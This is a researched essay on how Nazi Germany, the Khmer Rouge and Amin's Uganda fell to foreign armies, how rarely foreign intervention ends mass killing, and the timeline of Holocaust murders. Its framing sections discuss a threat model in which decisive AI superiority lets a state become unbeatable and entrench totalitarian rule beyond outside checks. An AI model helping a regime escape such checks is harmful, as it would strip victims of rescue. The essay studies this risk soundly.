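# Foreign military defeat as the end of genocidal regimes

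## The three regimes and the terms used

Three governments that killed civilians on a very large scale in the twentieth century lost power to foreign armies. Soviet, American, British and other Allied forces conquered Nazi Germany, which surrendered in May 1945. Vietnam invaded Cambodia at the end of 1978 and by 7 January 1979 had taken the capital, Phnom Penh, from the Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that had ruled the country for nearly four years. In April 1979 Tanzanian troops and Ugandan exiles reached Kampala and ended the government of Idi Amin, the army commander who had seized power in Uganda in 1971.

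Foreign armies ended these regimes. Some people who study artificial intelligence now ask what would happen if no foreign army could, because a state with far better AI than any other might become too strong to attack. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an essay from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, lists three forces that have brought down totalitarian regimes so far: military defeat by outsiders, resistance from inside, and the trouble that follows when a leader dies or steps aside. It includes Nazi Germany and the Khmer Rouge among the regimes that fell to outsiders, and suggests that advanced AI could weaken all three forces. It does not list Amin's government, which was probably too disorderly to count as totalitarian.

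An outside check is anything beyond a regime's borders that can end or restrain it, above all the armed forces of other states. An internal check is anything inside the state that can do so, such as a coup, a revolt, a succession, or officials or soldiers who refuse orders.

### Foreign defeat

Foreign defeat means the military overthrow of a regime by another state's forces, alone or with local allies. Local allies can make a case look more domestic than it was. Tufts University's *Uganda*, one of a set of case studies on how atrocities end, describes Amin's fall as a coup by the Uganda National Liberation Front with Tanzanian backing, yet the researchers classify it as an international military defeat. The classification seems more accurate, because the Tanzanian army set out to retake the Kagera region after Amin invaded it, then fought alongside the Ugandans all the way to Kampala. Vietnam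 also had local allies in Cambodia. Tufts University's *Introducing the case studies* reports that Khmer Rouge defectors fled to Vietnam and asked for military help, and that Vietnam announced a Cambodian liberation front shortly before it invaded.

Most mass killing that stops ends in some way other than foreign defeat. *How very massive atrocities end* (Conley and Hazlett 2021), which uses the Tufts cases as evidence, distinguishes defeat from two other endings. Killing ends as planned when the perpetrators have achieved what they wanted, often by eliminating the people they saw as a threat. It ends by strategic shift when the perpetrators stay in power but turn to other means. The study's category of defeat includes defeat by domestic forces, so foreign defeat is only part of it. Even after a foreign force defeats a regime, others can carry out killings, as happened in Uganda.

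### Genocide and mass killing

The 1948 Genocide Convention defines genocide as certain acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, as such. The acts are killing members of the group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, imposing living conditions calculated to destroy the group physically, imposing measures to prevent births, and forcibly transferring the group's children to another group. There is no minimum number of deaths. The definition is still narrow, because its closed list of groups leaves out political opponents, social classes and disabled people, and because the perpetrators must intend to destroy the group as such. Intent is hard to prove, and a court usually has to infer it from what people ordered and did.

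Mass killing is the general term for the deliberate killing of very large numbers of unarmed people, whatever the group or motive. Nearly every genocide is a mass killing, but many mass killings are not genocides. Researchers who set a minimum death toll choose very different numbers. The Early Warning Project, which the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum (USHMM) runs to forecast atrocities, requires at least 1,000 civilians of a particular group to be killed within a year or less. Researchers at Tufts University, who wanted only the worst cases since 1945, set the minimum at 50,000. The museum's staff concede in *What Constitutes a Mass Killing?* that the question has no single right answer.

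The museum's definition counts deaths from forced starvation, forced relocation or forced labour as deliberate if the perpetrators could reasonably have expected widespread deaths, which covers many of the deaths in Cambodia. As Early Warning Project's *Mass Killing Onsets and Endings Through 2023* explains, the definition generally excludes attacks by an armed group on civilians in another country. That exclusion makes sense for forecasting which country will turn on its own people, but it would be a bad rule for the 1940s, since most victims of Nazi Germany lived in countries that Germany had invaded.

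The Holocaust is the clearest case of genocide. Nazi Germany and its collaborators murdered six million Jews because they were Jews, about 2.7 million of them at five killing centres and about 2 million in mass shootings, according to USHMM's *How Many People did the Nazis Murder?*. A further 800,000 to 1,000,000 died in ghettos and camps through deliberate privation, disease, brutal treatment and arbitrary violence. The National WWII Museum's *The Holocaust* also classes the killing of more than 250,000 Roma as genocide. Other Nazi killings were also mass killings but fit the term genocide less well. The regime murdered between 250,000 and 300,000 disabled people, a group that the convention does not protect, and around 3.3 million Soviet prisoners of war, who were soldiers of many nationalities.

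Cambodia is a harder case. The Extraordinary Chambers in the Courts of Cambodia (ECCC), a tribunal set up in Phnom Penh by the Cambodian government and the United Nations, found genocide against two minorities, the Muslim Cham and the ethnic Vietnamese. The findings in the ECCC's *Summary of Judgement in Case 002/02* (2018) illustrate what "as such" requires in practice. At a security centre in the village of Trea in 1978, Khmer Rouge personnel checked whether each prisoner was Cham, executed those they judged to be, and spared the rest. The judges found that the policy towards the Vietnamese was to expel them until late 1976 and to destroy them from April 1977. They held that only the later policy was genocide, though the expulsions were a crime against humanity.

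According to *Trial Chamber Case 002/02 Against Nuon Chea and Khieu Samphan* (2020), the judges convicted both men of genocide against the Vietnamese, but convicted only Nuon Chea, the party's second-in-command, of genocide against the Cham. Nuon Chea died in 2019 before the court could hear his appeal. In 2022 the ECCC affirmed the conviction of Khieu Samphan, the former head of state.

Yet most of the killing was done by Khmer, the country's majority, to other Khmer. The tribunal convicted on other charges for those killings, including murder, extermination, enslavement and political persecution as crimes against humanity. At least 11,742 prisoners were executed at or near the S-21 prison in Phnom Penh alone, and the prison existed mainly to hold party members and revolutionary soldiers whom the leadership suspected of being enemies.

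Many Cambodians call all of the Khmer Rouge's killing genocide. Killean (2022), in *Symposium on the ECCC*, points out that the Khmer term, *prolai pouch-sas*, translates as the elimination of a people or a nation, and that a 1979 trial of Pol Pot, the Khmer Rouge leader, used a broader definition than the Genocide Convention's. The legal dispute is over whether a nation's own majority can be the protected group. One of the tribunal's international judges thought that the group could not be nearly the entire population, "otherwise the notion no longer makes sense". Judge You Ottara disagreed, arguing in a separate opinion that the court could have asked whether the Cambodian nation of 1975 could survive without the people whom the Khmer Rouge set out to destroy, though he did not say what the answer would have been. The convention's words "in part" give his reading some support, but a conviction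 would still require a good deal of evidence about intent. The dispute matters little to how such a regime ends, because one invasion overthrew the people who were killing both Cham and Khmer.

Amin's killings are usually called mass killing, and that seems right, though the aid charity World Vision calls them genocide in *Uganda genocide*. The best argument for genocide comes from his first months in power, when, according to Tufts University's researchers, purges of Acholi and Langi soldiers and police killed an estimated 5,000 to 6,000 people. But Amin's men seem to have targeted these groups because they assumed them to be loyal to Milton Obote, the president he had overthrown. Later, soldiers killed at their own discretion, sometimes to settle private scores, and by the end nearly every ethnic group had lost people. Amin also expelled the country's Asian community, as Human Rights Watch's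 *Uganda* (2003) records, but under the distinction the Phnom Penh judges drew, expulsion alone does not count as destruction.

It is also unclear how much of the killing Amin was responsible for. The Wilson Center's *Looking Back at the 1971 Uganda Coup* quotes the political scientist Ali Mazrui, who thought that decentralized violence had probably killed many more Ugandans than the regime's purposeful brutality. If he was right, intent to destroy a group is even harder to find, and even the term "mass killing by the regime" should be used with some care. The government still bears responsibility, though, because its 1971 decree letting soldiers detain anyone they thought guilty of sedition licensed much of the disorder.

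### Dates and deaths

For Germany, adding up the USHMM's figures for each group gives about 12 million dead. An older tally by the museum, reproduced by the Jewish Virtual Library, includes around 7 million Soviet civilians, of whom 1.3 million were Jews already counted among the six million. Adding the non-Jewish Soviet civilians brings the total to more than 17 million. The Cambodian range comes from *The boundaries of genocide* (Heuveline 2015), which models the country's population to estimate excess deaths, meaning those beyond what would have occurred anyway. Its median estimate is 1.9 million, or 21 percent of the population at risk.

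The Ugandan figures have the weakest basis. The International Commission of Jurists, a human rights body, wrote in 1977 that no reliable estimate was yet possible. *Notes on the Civil and Political Strife in Uganda* (1982) puts the toll as high as 100,000, which is the low end of the range that Human Rights Watch repeats from a committee of the New York City Bar Association.

| Regime | Years in power | Attacker | Date of fall | Range of deaths |
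|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi Germany | 1933–1945 | Soviet Union, United States, Britain and allies | 8 May 1945 | About 12 million to more than 17 million |
| Khmer Rouge (Cambodia) | 1975–1979 | Vietnam, with a Cambodian front | 7 January 1979 | 1.2 million to 2.8 million |
| Idi Amin (Uganda) | 1971–1979 | Tanzania, with Ugandan exiles | 11 April 1979 | 100,000 to 500,000 |

The ranges are wide partly because some counts include only executions and other violent deaths, while others add deaths from hunger, disease and overwork under the regime's policies. According to The Phnom Penh Post's *KRT releases demographic survey results*, the tribunal's demographers put violent deaths in Cambodia at 800,000 to 1.3 million and all deaths at 1.75 million to 2.2 million.

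### Unbeatable at home, or ruler of the world

Decisive AI superiority means a lead in AI large enough that no other state or coalition could defeat its holder. The definition includes coalitions because it took one to defeat Germany. A state with extremely capable systems would have no such lead if its rivals had them too, and a lead that exists one year may be gone the next. Whether any state could get that far ahead is a separate question from what would follow if one did. The definition doesn't specify how the lead would work in war, but 80,000 Hours mentions cyberattacks that disable an enemy's equipment, faster reactions, more accurate strikes and the coordination of large numbers of autonomous weapons.

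A regime can be unbeatable at home without ruling the world. It is unbeatable at home if an invasion would fail, or if every possible invader expects it to. To rule the world, it must make other countries obey, either by conquest or by compellence, which means forcing states to act by threatening them. 80,000 Hours is mostly concerned with something close to world rule. Its "stable totalitarianism" requires a regime to emerge, dominate all or a substantial part of the world, and then entrench itself indefinitely. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of this below 1 percent, in a calculation it calls highly simplified. That estimate should not reassure anyone about regimes that are unbeatable only at home. The Khmer Rouge committed genocide while ruling one poor country for less than four years, and 80,000 Hours itself suspects that entrenchment inside a single powerful state may be the most likely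 way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future.

For victims, an unbeatable regime differs from a world government partly in whom it can reach. The Khmer Rouge and Amin killed mostly inside their own borders, so safety from invasion would have been enough to let them carry on. The Nazis could not have killed most of their victims without first conquering other countries; the mass shootings alone took place in more than 1,500 cities, towns and villages across occupied eastern Europe. The two also differ in the outside pressure they face. Other states can take in refugees from an unbeatable regime, refuse to trade with it or help its dissidents, but a world government would have no other states to pressure it. Neither definition covers internal checks, and a regime that no foreign army could beat might still fall to its own generals.

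### Three cases chosen for their ending

The table includes these three regimes because foreign armies ended them, so it cannot show how common that ending is. One could as easily list three regimes that killed on this scale and stayed in power. Conley and Hazlett studied all 43 atrocities since 1945 that killed at least 50,000 civilians, and they attribute the end of only four mainly to armed foreign intervention.

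The choice of cases skews the picture in another way. Germany invaded the Soviet Union, the Khmer Rouge raided Vietnam, and Amin's army crossed into Tanzania. Each regime attacked a stronger or more determined state, which then destroyed it or helped to. The sample therefore omits regimes that leave their neighbours in peace and those with an effective protector, a stronger state that shields a regime from attack or punishment. To judge the harm if foreign defeat no longer ended such regimes, one would want a hazard rate, which is the chance per year that a regime, or an episode of killing, ends, given that it has lasted until then. Three cases that all ended the same way cannot supply one, because they leave out the regimes that foreign armies did not attack.

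## How often mass killing ends by foreign defeat

A fair count has to start with mass killings in general and then look at how each one ended. Conley and Hazlett did this in a 2021 article in the *Journal of Peace Research*. Their list covers killing by armed groups as well as governments, and four of its 43 episodes (about 9 percent) ended mainly through armed foreign intervention. Foreign defeat therefore looks like a rare way for mass killing to end, although the figure depends on several choices about what to count.

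### Counting episodes and endings

The case studies behind the article, which Tufts University publishes, cover killings of civilians and other unarmed people, such as prisoners of war, within a single country. An episode starts in the first year with more than 5,000 deaths and ends in the last such year, as long as the next two years stay below that level. If a different perpetrator kills more than 5,000 people during those two years, the researchers count this as a separate episode.

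Deaths from starvation and exposure count if the victims were under the perpetrators' direct control, for example in a camp. The World Peace Foundation, the research institute at Tufts that ran the project, says it tried to exclude deaths from the general hardship of war and looked for the lowest credible death toll. Both choices make it harder for an episode to reach 50,000 deaths. An earlier version of the collection had 40 cases and also required that the 50,000 deaths occur within five years.

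Uganda counts as two episodes under the rules. The first ended with Amin's fall. The second was the killing under Milton Obote, who regained power after the war. The World Peace Foundation attributes the end of that killing to domestic insurgents, mainly the National Resistance Army, which took control of the country in January 1986.

The World Peace Foundation's *New Dataset and Typology*, which reproduces part of the article's introduction, gives the breakdown by type of ending.

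| How the killing ended | Episodes | Share | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 16 | 37% | 3.9 years |
| Strategic shift | 16 | 37% | 7.3 years (with defeat) |
| Defeat, foreign or domestic | 11 | 26% | 7.3 years (with strategic shift) |

In 32 of the 43 episodes, nobody defeated the perpetrators. Guatemala is an example of mass killing that ended as planned. Between 1981 and 1983 the army killed some 100,000 to 150,000 Maya in a campaign against guerrillas, and it stopped when commanders judged that the surviving communities were under control. One military leader described this as having "killed them enough".

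A strategic shift is less final. In 1992, as part of a longer civil war, Sudan's government tried to destroy the Nuba people's way of life in the mountains. The Nuba resisted, the army tired, and officers who wanted only to contain the rebels won an argument with party members who wanted to transform Nuba society. The government kept fighting the Nuba, though less intensively, and could still have launched another such campaign.

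Mass killings that ended as the perpetrators planned were usually shorter than other mass killings. The most likely reason is that the perpetrators were strong enough to finish quickly, though the averages alone can't establish that. Outsiders often had little time to act, and sometimes far less than the averages suggest. In Rwanda in 1994, the great majority of the massacres took place in the first three weeks, though the genocide lasted until rebels won the war in July.

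### The four foreign interventions

The case studies identify three of the four: Bangladesh in 1971, and Cambodia and Uganda in 1979. Of these, only Bangladesh does not involve one of the three regimes at the centre of this subject. Until 1971 it was East Pakistan, more than 1,000 miles from the rest of the country. A party that wanted autonomy for the east won the 1970 elections there by a wide margin, and in March 1971 the Pakistani army attacked, killing party activists, students, Bengali soldiers, Hindus and many others. The World Peace Foundation's *Bangladesh* puts the deaths at up to 500,000 and calls this a very rough estimate.

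By October the army and the Bengali guerrillas had fought to a stalemate. India then put one of its generals in charge of a joint force of Indian troops and Bengali fighters and expanded its operations inside East Pakistan. Pakistan bombed Indian airfields, India began a full intervention on 3 December, and the Pakistani army in the east surrendered on 16 December. Two days before the surrender, a pro-Pakistan militia was still rounding up and killing writers, professors and doctors in Dhaka.

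The foundation's researchers name the Indian intervention as the primary cause of the ending. That seems right, but it may give India too much credit for stopping the massacres themselves. De Waal, Meierhenrich and Conley-Zilkic write in *How Mass Atrocities End* that divisions among Pakistan's leaders had already reduced the violence considerably, and that most of the targeted killing had stopped some months before India invaded. De Waal directs the World Peace Foundation, and Conley-Zilkic is the Conley of the 2021 dataset, so this qualification comes from inside the same project.

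However, India may have prevented more deaths by ending the war than by stopping executions. The demographers Curlin, Chen and Hussain studied about 120,000 people in a rural district and found that the death rate rose from 15 to 21 per thousand during the war year, with the monthly rate rising and falling with the fighting. Food was scarce, and the foundation's researchers think that many lives were saved because the war was short.

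The fourth case is harder to identify. The dating rule makes Iraq unlikely, although de Waal and colleagues include the American-led invasion of 2003 among the interventions that ended mass killing. The Anfal, Saddam Hussein's campaign against the Kurds in the 1980s, ended more than a decade before the invasion. It stopped once his forces had met their military objectives, according to *Genocide and the canon of historical tragedy*, an essay from the Social Science Research Council, an American research body. The World Peace Foundation's *List of Cases* has a second Iraqi entry, but it covers the violence that followed the invasion.

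Only three of the four interventions brought regime change, so foreign defeat in the strict sense, the overthrow of a regime, accounts for 3 of 43 endings, or 7 percent. Bangladesh is a borderline case because India ended Pakistani rule in the east, where a new state replaced it, but did not overthrow the government in West Pakistan.

Conley and Hazlett also found that no armed foreign intervention that stayed neutral had ended killing on this scale. The UN force in Rwanda, for example, saved thousands of people but did not stop the genocide. The American and UN intervention in Somalia in 1992 briefly interrupted the violence and then became a party to it. Conley and Hazlett's finding covers only how the killing ended, not whether interventions saved lives or lowered death rates. The World Peace Foundation adds that interventions against the perpetrators do not always succeed, and that some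 have contributed to further atrocities.

Defeat comes primarily from domestic forces, according to the foundation's summary. This fits the figures, since domestic forces were mainly responsible for seven of the 11 defeats if the other four were the interventions. Rwanda is usually counted as a domestic defeat because the Rwandan Patriotic Front, the rebel army that won the war, drew on the same ethnic group as the victims. But the Front had also invaded the country in 1990, so the distinction between foreign and domestic defeat can be unclear.

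### How firm the 9 percent is

With only four cases, chance could easily have produced a different number. A common way to express this is a 95 percent confidence interval. The Wilson formula, which works better than the textbook one when counts are small, uses the observed share p, the number of episodes n and a constant z of 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Foreign intervention ended 4 of the 43 episodes, or about 9 percent. With so few episodes, the data are compatible with a rate anywhere from roughly 4 to 22 percent (95 percent Wilson interval, 0.126 ± 0.090).

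Conley and Hazlett tried to include every episode of this size since 1945 rather than draw a sample, so the interval makes sense only if those 43 episodes are regarded as one possible outcome of conditions that could have produced others and will go on producing more. The calculation also assumes that the episodes are independent. At least three of the four interventions happened between 1971 and 1979, two of them within a few months of each other, so particular features of that decade may have mattered a good deal. The true uncertainty is probably greater than the formula suggests.

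The share also depends on the list's starting date. The list covers only killing after 1945, so it omits Nazi Germany, although it includes reprisals against ethnic Germans and the deaths of German prisoners in Soviet hands. Adding Germany would raise the share to 5 of 44, but adding it alone would repeat the mistake of choosing cases by how they ended. The SSRC essay describes three other early cases: the German army's killing of the Herero in what is now Namibia, the Ottoman killing of the Armenians, and the violence of Stalin's rule, counted here as one episode. The Herero and Armenian killings stopped mainly because the perpetrators thought they had finished, and Stalin could start and stop his campaigns at will. With all four added, the share is 5 of 47. Adding Japan's killing of civilians in occupied China, which ended with its defeat in 1945, would make it 6 of 48.

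A count of episodes also gives every episode the same weight. Germany killed at least 12 million people, far above the 50,000 needed to qualify, so in any list that included Germany, foreign defeat would account for a much larger share of the deaths than of the endings. This suggests that, in a rare case, a very large number of people could die if no foreign power defeats the regime.

The dataset includes a second possible ending for nine of the 43 cases, where Conley and Hazlett thought that other analysts might reach a different conclusion. An alternative ending affects the 9 percent figure only if it moves a case into or out of the group that foreign armies ended, and each such move changes the share by a little over two percentage points. For example, an analyst who believes that Pakistan's generals had largely given up the massacres on their own might remove Bangladesh from that group,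 which would leave 3 of 43.

Lowering the death threshold changes the share more. *Introducing the Targeted Mass Killing Dataset* (Butcher, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2020) identifies 201 episodes between 1946 and 2017. It includes any year in which an organised armed force deliberately killed 25 or more civilians from an ethnic, religious or political group, if the force meant to destroy the group or to make its members fear for the group's survival. The share drops to 2 percent if all four interventions fall within the 201 and no foreign army ended any of the smaller episodes.

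| What changes | Foreign interventions | Episodes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Conley and Hazlett count | 4 | 43 | 9.3% |
| One of the four recoded | 3 | 43 | 7.0% |
| One more case recoded as a foreign intervention | 5 | 43 | 11.6% |
| Nazi Germany added | 5 | 44 | 11.4% |
| Germany and three other early cases added | 5 | 47 | 10.6% |
| Japan's killings in China added as well | 6 | 48 | 12.5% |
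| Episodes from 25 deaths a year, no other foreign endings | 4 | 201 | 2.0% |

The last row is almost certainly too low, because foreign armies did act in some of the smaller cases. Serbia gave in over Kosovo after sustained NATO bombing, and Kosovo is not among the 43. More generally, when an intervention succeeds early, the death toll stays too low for the episode to make the list. Butcher and colleagues raise this objection against an older American dataset on genocide, which leaves out attempts that outsiders thwarted. Their possible examples are East Timor in 1999, and Libya and Ivory Coast in 2011. The objection applies more strongly to a threshold of 50,000. Conley and Hazlett warn that they describe only the worst atrocities and that smaller ones may differ. The high threshold is still better for the regimes at issue here, since they all killed on that scale, but the 9 percent does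 not measure everything that foreign armies achieve.

Foreign intervention ended four episodes, but that count is not a success rate. Such endings could be rare because intervention usually fails or because governments seldom attempt it. These counts do not distinguish between the two, so they do not show how often intervention would have worked if more governments had tried it.

### Killing that stops without a rescuer

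Bellamy's *When states go bad* (2015), a survey of mass killings by states since 1945, also describes foreign armed intervention as "extremely rare". It found that around half of the killings ended only when the perpetrators themselves decided to stop, usually because they had accomplished their goals. That share falls between the 37 percent that Conley and Hazlett classify as ending as planned and the 74 percent they get by adding strategic shifts, though the definitions differ and Bellamy left out killings by non-state groups. The two surveys cover the same decades and presumably many of the same killings, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

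Bellamy argues that, since armed intervention is rarely an option, outsiders should think about how to change the perpetrators' incentives or encourage dissent among their leaders. He concedes that this can be unpleasant. Negotiating to secure the killers' core interests may save lives even if it feels immoral, whereas arming rebels because it feels right may lead to a long civil war with more atrocities. His argument is reasonable about what governments can do in most cases, but it is less helpful for dealing with a regime that has no interest in stopping.

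De Waal and colleagues argue that the way people tell the story of genocide has hidden how rare rescue is. They say the Holocaust and Rwanda dominate the study of genocide, and people have learned from those two cases to expect that either the killers complete the extermination or an outside army stops them. The SSRC essay traces the same expectation to the main exhibition of the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, which first puts visitors in the position of the American soldiers who liberated Dachau. The liberation of 1945 became a model for how genocide should end everywhere.

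The critics reply that killers also stop because they have won, fall out among themselves, grow tired, or meet resistance they can't overcome. Some victims also escape. During Somalia's civil war, militias drove the Bantu people of the Jubba Valley off their land. Virtually all of them fled to Kenya, and many later resettled in the United States. De Waal and colleagues describe this as an admission of defeat, but also as humane and realistic given the limited options. It depended on other countries admitting the refugees, which is also an outside check, though no foreign army fought for them.

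Rwanda does not quite fit the two-outcome account either. A rebel army defeated the perpetrators, and the French force that arrived during the genocide saved some survivors but also let the killers escape to Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

The World Peace Foundation's *How Mass Atrocities End*, a summary of the project's findings, says the researchers worried that stories of rescue were "inadvertently lowering the bar for military intervention". This concern could have affected their results, because deciding what mainly caused an ending involves judgement. But they recorded their doubtful cases, and in Bangladesh they credited the foreign army despite evidence that the killing was already slowing. Their views seem unlikely to have produced the low number of endings by foreign defeat.

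A better objection is that the average mixes two kinds of regime. De Waal and colleagues distinguish violence that serves some other purpose, such as crushing a rebellion, from violence that the perpetrators pursue for its own sake. They place the Nazi and Rwandan governments in the latter group because both diverted resources from a war they were losing to keep killing. Neither stopped before it was overthrown. The large share of episodes that end by choice is therefore a poor guide to regimes of that kind, and the chance that defeat will be needed is far higher than 26 percent. Two cases are too few to estimate that chance, and it can be hard to tell the two kinds of regime apart while the killing is going on.

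The Khmer Rouge are a good example of how hard these cases are to classify. The SSRC essay groups them with other communist governments that killed in waves and could stop the killing as easily as start it, which implies that the killing might have stopped without Vietnam's invasion. But the historian Ben Kiernan, whose work the Tufts case study cites, places the "most horrific slaughter" in the regime's last six months, in the areas bordering Vietnam. There was no sign of a halt when Vietnam invaded.

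Killers who stop by choice may start again. The SSRC essay points out that most endings are the end of one episode, with the perpetrators still able to begin another. Stalin, Mao and the governments of Sudan could all have done so. A defeat that removes the regime takes that ability from the people who held power, which is a reason to value defeat more highly than its 9 percent share of endings would suggest. In Uganda, however, the next government killed on a similar scale.

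Foreign influence also extends beyond the cases that foreign armies ended. Strategic shifts can be a response to increasing military, political or economic harm to the perpetrators, and Conley and Hazlett recorded separately whether foreign actors had substantially influenced each shift. In recent decades, strategic shifts have made up a larger share of endings and killings that ended as planned a smaller one, while the share ending in defeat has changed little.

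The World Peace Foundation's *How Mass Atrocities End*, a briefing on a 2016 book of the same name, suggests that during the Cold War governments could use overwhelming force against civilians and keep their place in the international community, so they mostly carried on until they had met their objectives. From the 1990s that became harder, partly because of international mediation, peacekeeping and a stronger emphasis on human rights. But the book argues that national politics, not foreign policy, decides how atrocities end, and it warns against crediting any single foreign measure.

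If this account of the change since the 1990s is right, foreign pressure has helped to make killing carried out as planned less common, even where no foreign army was involved. A regime with nothing to fear from other states would escape that pressure as well as the risk of invasion. The 4 episodes in 43 would then be only part of the effect of outside checks, though the dataset can't be used to estimate the rest.

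## Nazi Germany: how conquest stopped the killing and why it came late

The defeat of Nazi Germany ended the Holocaust, but it came too late for most of the victims because the regime killed them in the years when no enemy army could reach them.

The murders depended on conquest because most of Europe's Jews lived outside Germany. In 1933 about 525,000 Jews lived in Germany, roughly one in eighteen of Europe's 9.5 million. Poland had about 3 million and the European part of the Soviet Union about 2.5 million, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Jewish Population of Europe in 1933*. Inside Germany the Nazis robbed Jews and drove many abroad.

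### How murder followed the front

German forces took western Poland in September 1939 and much of northern and western Europe in 1940. In Poland they crowded Jews into ghettos, where many thousands died of hunger and disease. Systematic mass murder began with the attack on the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. SS and police squads called Einsatzgruppen followed the army and, with police battalions and local helpers, shot Jews in town after town. At first they shot mostly men, but within weeks they were killing women and children too. The army took Kyiv on 19 September. Ten days later the killers began a two-day massacre at Babyn Yar, a ravine on the edge of the city, and reported killing 33,771 Jews.

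That figure comes from the killers' own records. Between June 1941 and April 1942, the Berlin staff of Reinhard Heydrich, who ran the security police, compiled 195 reports on the squads' activities. The historian Christopher Browning calls these reports by far the richest surviving record of the shootings. His expert report appears on Holocaust Denial on Trial, a website about the libel suit that the Holocaust denier David Irving lost in 2000. In *The Destruction of the European Jews*, Hilberg (1985) counted under 100,000 Jewish deaths from 1933 to the end of 1940, and 1.1 million in 1941.

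The killing spread west from the newly conquered Soviet territory. Peter Longerich, another historian who gave evidence against Irving, writes in a report also published by Holocaust Denial on Trial that mass murder began in the occupied Soviet areas in June 1941, spread to other parts of eastern and south-eastern Europe that autumn, and had become a working system for killing all of Europe's Jews by July 1942. Fifteen senior officials met at a villa on the Wannsee, a lake in Berlin, on 20 January 1942 to coordinate the deportations. German History in Documents and Images notes that the programme they approved was already well under way. The first killing centre, Chełmno, had opened in December 1941.

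### The peak in 1942

Operation Reinhard was the code name for the murder of the Jews of occupied Poland. Its three camps, Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka, existed only to kill the people whom trains delivered to them. For a long time historians knew how many people had been killed better than how quickly. In *Quantifying the Holocaust* (2019), the mathematical biologist Lewi Stone worked out the pace from railway records. He used a list of about 480 deportation trains that the historian Yitzhak Arad compiled in the 1980s. It gave each train's date, place of origin, destination and number of victims. Stone added the documented deaths at Auschwitz and in mass shootings, then plotted the killing over time.

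The Los Angeles Times' *At the peak of the Holocaust, Nazis murdered more than 14,000 Jews* (2019) reported Stone's finding that German forces and their helpers killed at least 1.32 million Jews in August, September and October 1942, an average of 14,348 a day. Firing squads shot about 292,000 of the victims, and the rest were gassed, usually within hours of reaching a camp. In an article for The Conversation, Stone gave a rounder figure of about 1.5 million in 100 days. The surge followed an order of 19 July from Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, to kill almost every Jew in German-occupied Poland by the end of the year.

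The epidemiologist Tammes (2022), in *An Epidemiological Perspective on the Investigation of Genocide*, disputed Stone's claim that this was faster than the Rwandan genocide. He argued that a daily count depends on the period chosen and on how many people the killers were targeting, and preferred a mortality rate, which divides deaths by the total months that people at risk lived through. His rate for Jews from August to October 1942 was 223 deaths per 1,000 person-months, against 396 for the Tutsi in 1994. He counted only Jews who eventually died, which if anything makes their rate too high, so his objection looks sound. It does not affect Stone's count of the dead. Using the same data, Tammes calculated that 68 percent of the 2.8 million victims he followed from March 1942 were dead by November.

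The killing slowed after October 1942, around the time the Soviet army surrounded the Germans at Stalingrad. Vergano's *The Nazis Killed 25% Of The Holocaust's Victims In Just Three Months* reports Stone's finding that it slowed because the camps had run out of people to kill in German-occupied Poland. The introduction to *Genetic and phylogeographic evidence for Jewish Holocaust victims* records that the SS closed Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka once they had served their purpose and carefully removed the traces. Most of Poland's Jews had therefore been killed, as the Nazis planned, more than a year before an Allied army arrived.

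The front could not slow the killing by drawing men away from it either, because a genocide that needs few soldiers can continue while the army is in serious trouble. De Waal and colleagues' point about resources diverted from a losing war may hold for later years, but Browning (1991), in *One Day in Jozefow*, found that the assault on the Polish ghettos took almost nothing from the fighting forces. The SS recruited Ukrainians, Lithuanians and Latvians from prisoner-of-war camps to clear the ghettos, and used German reserve policemen whom the army thought too old for the front. The average age in Reserve Police Battalion 101, from Hamburg, was 39.

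### Why the armies were so far away

In autumn 1942 the fighting at Stalingrad was some 1,600 kilometres east of Treblinka, and the Western Allies had no army on the European mainland. Germany had beaten France in six weeks in 1940, and Britain could not return alone. Stalin pressed for a landing in France from 1941, but the British and Americans, short of landing craft and afraid of a disaster on the beaches, put it off until 6 June 1944. The Soviet army did most of the fighting against Germany and did not retake Kyiv until November 1943.

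Browning estimates that some 75 to 80 percent of all the Holocaust's victims were still alive in mid-March 1942, and that eleven months later, in mid-February 1943, 75 to 80 percent were dead. The last German troops at Stalingrad had surrendered less than two weeks earlier, so the regime had already done most of its killing by the time the war had clearly turned.

### Hungary in 1944

The murder of Hungary's Jews is the best evidence that the prospect of defeat did not restrain the Nazis. Hungary was a German ally whose government had refused to hand over most of its Jews. In March 1944 German troops occupied the country to keep it from leaving the war. Between 14 May and 8 July, German officials and Hungarian police deported 437,402 Jews to Auschwitz in 147 trains, according to the Holocaust history site THMC. That was about 7,800 people a day, and the SS gassed most of them on arrival.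 The deportations continued after the Allies landed in Normandy on 6 June and after the Soviet army began an offensive on 22 June that wrecked Germany's Army Group Centre in Belarus.

The SSRC essay is right that only the loss of territory limited Nazi violence. But it also describes that violence as escalating throughout the Third Reich without a lull, and there was a lull in the murder of Jews. Hilberg's figures drop from 2.7 million deaths in 1942 to 500,000 in 1943, when few Jews remained within easy reach. They rise to 600,000 in 1944, when the occupation of Hungary put hundreds of thousands more into German hands.

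Hungary's own head of state, Miklós Horthy, stopped the deportation trains in early July. By then detailed reports about Auschwitz had reached the foreign press, the Pope, President Roosevelt and the King of Sweden had all appealed to him, and American planes had just bombed Budapest. He could also see that Germany was losing the war. Around 200,000 Jews were still in the capital. In October the Germans replaced him with the Arrow Cross, a Hungarian fascist party, whose men shot thousands of Jews beside the Danube and forced tens of thousands to march towards Austria. The killing was still going on when Soviet troops reached the main Budapest ghetto in January 1945 and found about 70,000 people alive inside it.

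### Liberation and the death marches

Soviet troops reached their first major camp, Majdanek near Lublin, on the night of 22 July 1944. That summer they also overran the sites of the three Operation Reinhard camps, but found no prisoners there. The table lists the museum's death tolls, the dates of the killing and the dates Soviet troops arrived. The University of Oregon's *Killing Centers* reproduces older, higher estimates of 550,000 to 600,000 deaths at Belzec.

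| Killing centre | Main periods of killing | Jews killed | Soviet arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belzec | March–December 1942 | About 435,000 | Summer 1944 |
| Sobibor | April–June 1942, October 1942–October 1943 | At least 167,000 | Summer 1944 |
| Treblinka | July 1942–August 1943 | About 925,000 | Summer 1944 |
| Chełmno | December 1941–March 1943, June–July 1944 | At least 167,000 | January 1945 |
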